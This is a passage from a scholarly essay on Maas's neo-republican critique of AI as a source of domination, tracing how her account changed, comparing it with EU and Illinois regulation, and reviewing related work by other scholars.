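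The Act also falls short of Maas's demand for external control. Of the uses on the same high-risk list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, so a company that makes credit-scoring software will check its own compliance. Maas thought such internal checks insufficient. Public authorities can still investigate, and bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain documents through the authority that supervises the market.

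Her complaint that nobody knew what an audit should look like also remains partly valid. The technical standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The Act does even less for participation. Maas and Moreno Inglés criticise its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, for leaving participation to companies. Under one, developers are asked to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", and under another, deployers "could" involve them in assessing a system's impact. Companies therefore keep the discretion that *Beyond Participatory AI* identified as the problem.

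Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. This meets Maas's demand for a check from outside the company, but only for frontier models, so it does not cover a bank's loan algorithm. An audit also does not by itself give the people affected by a system a way to contest its decisions.

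## How Maas revised the account and how others have used it

Maas changed her account a good deal after the article appeared. In 2022 she traced the potential for domination to people's dependence on machine learning systems and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for them. By January 2025, when she defended her dissertation, she held that everyone in a modern digital society lives under domination. She had also come to think the root cause was economic, because companies can release new technology before the public has any control over it.

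### The focus on harm

In *A Neo-Republican Critique of AI ethics* (2022), the companion article in the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, Maas argues that AI ethics concentrates on harm and neglects domination. She traces this to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they like unless they harm someone else, and to the underlying idea of freedom as non-interference. Her main evidence is Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's 2019 review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, in which the most common principles were transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. Maas reads all of these as ways to prevent or reduce harm, and a company could follow them all while still deciding alone what to build.

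This reading is a little strained. People who write guidelines calling for responsibility want much the same thing as neo-republicans, whatever their reasons. Mill is also an awkward target, since he opposed slavery even under a kind master. Maas replies that Mill opposed it because the slave might come to harm, whereas neo-republicans object to the slave's inferior standing. In her dissertation, she acknowledges that scholars dispute what Mill's principle means, and that Urbinati thinks it covers arbitrary power too. She also narrows her criticism to work in AI ethics aimed at improving how systems behave. Other writers, whom she calls a "second wave", already ask who should decide whether a system exists at all.

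Her case study is Cambridge Analytica, a company that used data from Facebook to profile voters and steer them towards a political side. The scandal broke in 2018, and most people discussed it as a violation of privacy. Maas asks why Facebook's users could not hold anyone to account, and gives three reasons:

- Leaving Facebook was costly, because a social network is useful only if other people are on it.
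- Users did not know about the profiling, so they could not object to it.
- The campaign had moved out of public view. A resident can protest against a poster in the neighbourhood or ask a canvasser to leave, but an advert aimed at one person is much harder to contest.

Maas considers the objection that the adverts may not have changed anyone's vote. She replies that a person who shoots at someone and misses has still done wrong, and that Cambridge Analytica should never have been able to try. This is a good answer to someone who cares only about results, but it doesn't quite show what is distinctive about domination. A defender of non-interference could also condemn the gunman and the company, because both made an attempt. Facebook in a year when nobody was misusing its data would have been a better example, because its users would have been just as unable to check what it did.

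The companion article also measures dependence differently. Following Lovett, Maas defines it by "exit costs", meaning what a person would lose by leaving, as that person judges it. Two women in equally controlling marriages may therefore depend on their husbands to different degrees, if only one can bear the thought of living alone. This fits poorly with Castelfranchi's idea that people can depend on something without knowing it. On the subjective measure, a loan applicant who wrongly believes another bank will accept her would depend less on the first bank, although her real options are no better.

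### From one bank to the whole of society

The dissertation reprints the 2022 article as its second chapter and the companion article as its third, with short reflections in between. In one of these, Maas concedes that the article's link between domination and AI systems in core parts of society "remains relatively underdeveloped". She explains that the article was meant to work out the power relation and promises a fuller argument later. Her description is fair, since the article treats dependence more carefully than accountability.

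Maas now calls the two sides "shapers" and "affected", and defines the second group more broadly than the article did, to include indirect end-users and society at large. In her conclusion, she asks how broad this group should be and returns to the example of Cambridge Analytica. The people affected might be those whose data the company took, the undecided voters it targeted, or only the voters it persuaded. The election result also affected Americans who had never used Facebook. She says her category of shapers has limitations too.

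Who is affected matters because, on a neo-republican view, the people under a power should control it. A bank could plausibly consult a representative group if a few thousand loan applicants are affected, but control looks more like a job for parliaments if the whole of society is.

Maas also becomes clearer about when people lose their freedom. As she reads Shoshana Zuboff, who coined "surveillance capitalism" for businesses that profit from personal data, people become less free when Google captures their data and nudges them. Maas criticises Zuboff for treating the loss of freedom as a consequence of uncontrolled power. She thinks that living under Google's uncontrolled power already makes people less free, so she no longer needs to speak of a mere potential for domination, as she did in 2022.

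Control in this sense need not be constant. Maas compares it to riding a horse that happens to be galloping where the rider wants to go. The rider can leave the horse alone and still be in control, provided she could turn it. Similarly, a loan applicant would need some way to change a decision that went wrong, but not a say in every decision about an algorithm.

In a chapter written with Jeroen van den Hoven, one of her supervisors, Maas moves the problem of accountability further away from the technology. They argue that people need to be able to trace a system's "deontic provenance", meaning who developed and deployed it and which political and legal institutions back it. Maas illustrates this with Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people that displayed security seals it had made itself. When its users' data leaked, no institution backed the site's promise of security. The problem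 didn't depend on an opaque algorithm, which suggests that opacity is only one way for power to escape control.

### The mugger in the park

Maas gives the fuller argument in the dissertation's last chapter and a three-page version in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025), published in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. The chapter starts from a puzzle raised by the political philosopher Dorothea Gädeke. A mugger who holds someone at gunpoint in a park seems clearly to dominate the victim, who is at his mercy. But if domination is the power to interfere, it is hard to say when it begins. It might begin when the mugger enters the park, in which case he might dominate everyone there.

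Gädeke answers that a mugger does not necessarily dominate his victim. If the victim can go to the police and expect them to act, the mugger has merely taken an opportunity. If the victim is a woman in a society where the police would not take her seriously, he dominates her, because social structures deny her any redress. Closing the park at night would prevent some muggings but would not change her standing in society.

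Maas thinks that AI systems raise the same questions about who dominates whom, and when. She compares three answers.

**The interactional account** follows Pettit. An AI system can interfere with people's basic liberties, the choices they need to function as equals in society, for example by denying them healthcare or benefits. This interference is arbitrary unless something forces the people behind the system to track the interests of those it affects. Maas finds the existing checks too weak. Transparency is not enough, because a dictator who announces his plans is still a dictator. She doubts that regulation is enough either, since OpenAI persuaded EU lawmakers not to class ChatGPT as high-risk, and industry employees often help write the technical standards the AI Act relies on.

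But this account runs into the mugger problem. Maas uses the example of a Dutch system for allocating childcare benefits, which she treats as fully automated for simplicity, though the real one only assisted officials. She has no children but might have some one day. Saying that the system already dominates her seems too broad. Yet if it dominates her only when it assesses her, then domination is just an act of interference, and neo-republicans insist that it is more than that.

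**The marginalised account** applies Gädeke's answer. The Dutch system was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks. On this account, immigrants with a marginalised background are always under "systemic" domination, and also under "interpersonal" domination when the system assesses them. Maas, a native Dutch citizen, would not be dominated even if it assessed her. The account specifies who is dominated and when, but Maas rejects it as an account of digital domination because the software only worsens an existing inequality. The account also leaves out people who belong to no oppressed group, such as the teachers and scriptwriters whose work ChatGPT disrupted.

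**The socio-economic account** is the one Maas accepts. She cites Torrance and von Hippel, who write that people who oppose an innovation must generally prove that it breaks the law or unreasonably endangers others. This is very hard with new technology. When Facebook began, hardly anyone could have foreseen the claim that its recommendation systems would help make genocide possible in Myanmar. Laws also tend to come late. OpenAI released ChatGPT, for example, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. Maas calls this situation "anarchic innovation", a phrase she borrows from Hussain. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development, with more than 30,000 signatures, was addressed to the AI labs, and Maas takes this as a sign that they hold the power.

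| Account | Who lives under domination | Who dominates them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactional | People whose basic liberties depend on a system | The people behind the system | Unclear |
| Marginalised | Groups that society already oppresses | Groups with power over them | Always, and more directly when a system assesses them |
| Socio-economic | Everyone in a modern digital society | Potential successful innovators | Always, and more directly when they are subject to a new, unregulated technology |

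### What this does to the 2022 argument

The biggest change is to the premise about accountability. In 2022 Maas blamed the technology for the lack of it. In the dissertation, Maas treats the technology's limits as only part of the explanation and argues that the deeper cause is that society lets companies innovate without public control. An algorithm that anyone could understand might therefore still dominate people.

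This gives her a better explanation of what machine learning adds to the power of a human loan officer. Lawmakers have had generations to regulate lending by people, but lending software could spread before they had written rules for it. The EU's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk AI fits this explanation well.

It also makes her 2022 remedies look incomplete. An audit of one bank's algorithm does nothing about the next product another company releases. Maas still wants regulation and stakeholder participation, but she now calls for public control of innovation in general. She suggests starting with an "enlightened" capitalism, in which businesses put the public interest before profit, though this is much vaguer than an external audit.

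The new account also has problems. Maas thought it too broad to say that a benefits system dominates her because she might have children one day, but she concludes that everyone lives under systemic domination because the next innovation might affect them. She could reply that the economic structure exposes everyone now, whatever they later choose to do. But Gädeke's structures place one group beneath another, as sexism places women beneath men. "Potential successful innovators" are not a group in that sense, because nobody knows who they are, and a software engineer could be one of them while being dominated by all the rest.

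It is also unclear what the account implies for strictly regulated sectors. Maas writes that it would be incorrect to speak of domination in healthcare and the car industry because they are much more regulated. Yet she also says that AI systems dominate people in healthcare, and her 2022 example is set in banking, which is heavily regulated too. The most sensible reading is that existing rules can fail to cover new software even in a regulated sector, in which case the domination should lessen as the rules are updated. But Maas also holds, with Pettit, that rules are insufficient unless the people affected have some control over them, so a bank could comply with every regulation and still dominate its applicants.

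In the abstract of the short version, Maas describes domination as a relation "between the AI and the person subjected to the AI". The chapter, however, treats such language as shorthand for the people who develop and deploy the system. This reading is closer to the 2022 article. It is also easier to defend, because software, unlike a company, cannot answer to the public for what it does.

### Reception

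So far, the 2022 article has most clearly influenced Maas's own later work. The companion article adopts its account of power, "Beyond Participatory AI" criticises the kind of participation the article recommended, and the chapter on digital domination cites it for the claim that automated decisions affect people's ability to reach their goals. These are self-citations, so they show how the idea developed but are little evidence of what other scholars think of it.

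Nobody appears to have published a sustained critique of the article. Some work on closely related questions does not draw on it. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) reviews earlier writing on AI and republican liberty (freedom as non-domination) but does not discuss Maas in that review. In *Computational Authority in Platform Society*, the sociologist Airoldi (2023) organises a survey of machine learning around the distinction between power-to and power-over, which Maas also uses, but does not cite her.

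Airoldi's survey is still a useful test of Maas's argument. Maas treats power-to as something people have, while Airoldi asks whether learning systems have it too. Some sociologists think they do, because the systems act in ways their developers did not determine. Airoldi warns that this view can make it harder to establish who is accountable, since developers and managers can claim they had no control. The same warning applies to the idea of a responsibility gap, which Maas relied on in 2022, because a bank that says nobody could have predicted its algorithm's behaviour is excusing itself as well as describing a problem.

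Airoldi also describes a kind of power that dependence does not explain. People often defer to an algorithm because they believe it is objective, as when a surgeon follows an AI system's advice to operate, even though the surgeon may not need the system. This "computational authority" weakens when people see the system make mistakes, whereas an applicant who no longer trusts a bank's algorithm still needs its approval.

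Others have reached the same general worry by different routes. *Unraveling the Interconnected Axes of Heterogeneity in Machine Learning* (2023) describes how control over knowledge and resources makes society dependent on a few powerful organisations whose accountability is uncertain. It also makes the point that letting an organisation deploy a model should not mean giving up the power to regulate and audit it. Maas's contribution is to explain why such power would be wrong even if nobody abused it.

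In "Rule by Automation" (2022), which Hamilton discusses, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram take the view that contrasts most sharply with Maas's. They argue that automated government could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and do not get hungry or proud. But they attach a condition. In their example, also a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge decisions and the algorithm does not simply pass on its creators' will. Maas could accept nearly all of this, and the disagreement is mostly about how often the condition holds.

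### Platforms and systems people cannot leave

Most writers on digital domination have focused on online platforms. James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad study gig workers, whose apps assign and schedule their jobs. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their work, workers cannot contest what they earn for a task because prices change, and the algorithm reinforces the power that bosses already had. Uğur Aytaç, who sat on Maas's doctoral committee, argues that social media dominates people as citizens by affecting their capacity to take part in politics. Hoeksema's *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* traces domination by platforms to underlying social structures, a position close to Maas's later view.

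Hamilton writes about advertising and social media. In one of his examples, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that adverts on other devices do not spoil the surprise. The algorithm has not interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour because of what it might do, much as a slave anticipates his master's wishes. Hamilton adds that platforms give executives and foreign parties influence over elections, and that national governments struggle to hold multinational companies to account.

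Maas thinks that this focus on platforms misses the more serious cases. She argues that people can avoid Google or Facebook and still manage reasonably well, but cannot live in a modern society without being subject to the systems used in healthcare, the courts and public administration. This is a good reason to look beyond platforms, though the difference between them and other systems is less clear than she suggests. In her companion article, she held that some users could lose too much by leaving Facebook. Leaving an app may also be harder for a driver who earns a living through it than forgoing a loan is for an applicant who wants some spare money.

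Accountability also matters, not just being able to leave. People may be unable to avoid a public agency's system, but the agency answers to courts and an elected parliament, though these sometimes work badly. The Dutch benefits system, for example, did great damage before a parliamentary inquiry examined it. A global platform is easier to leave, but its users have no parliament to oversee it, and the governments they elect may have little control over it.
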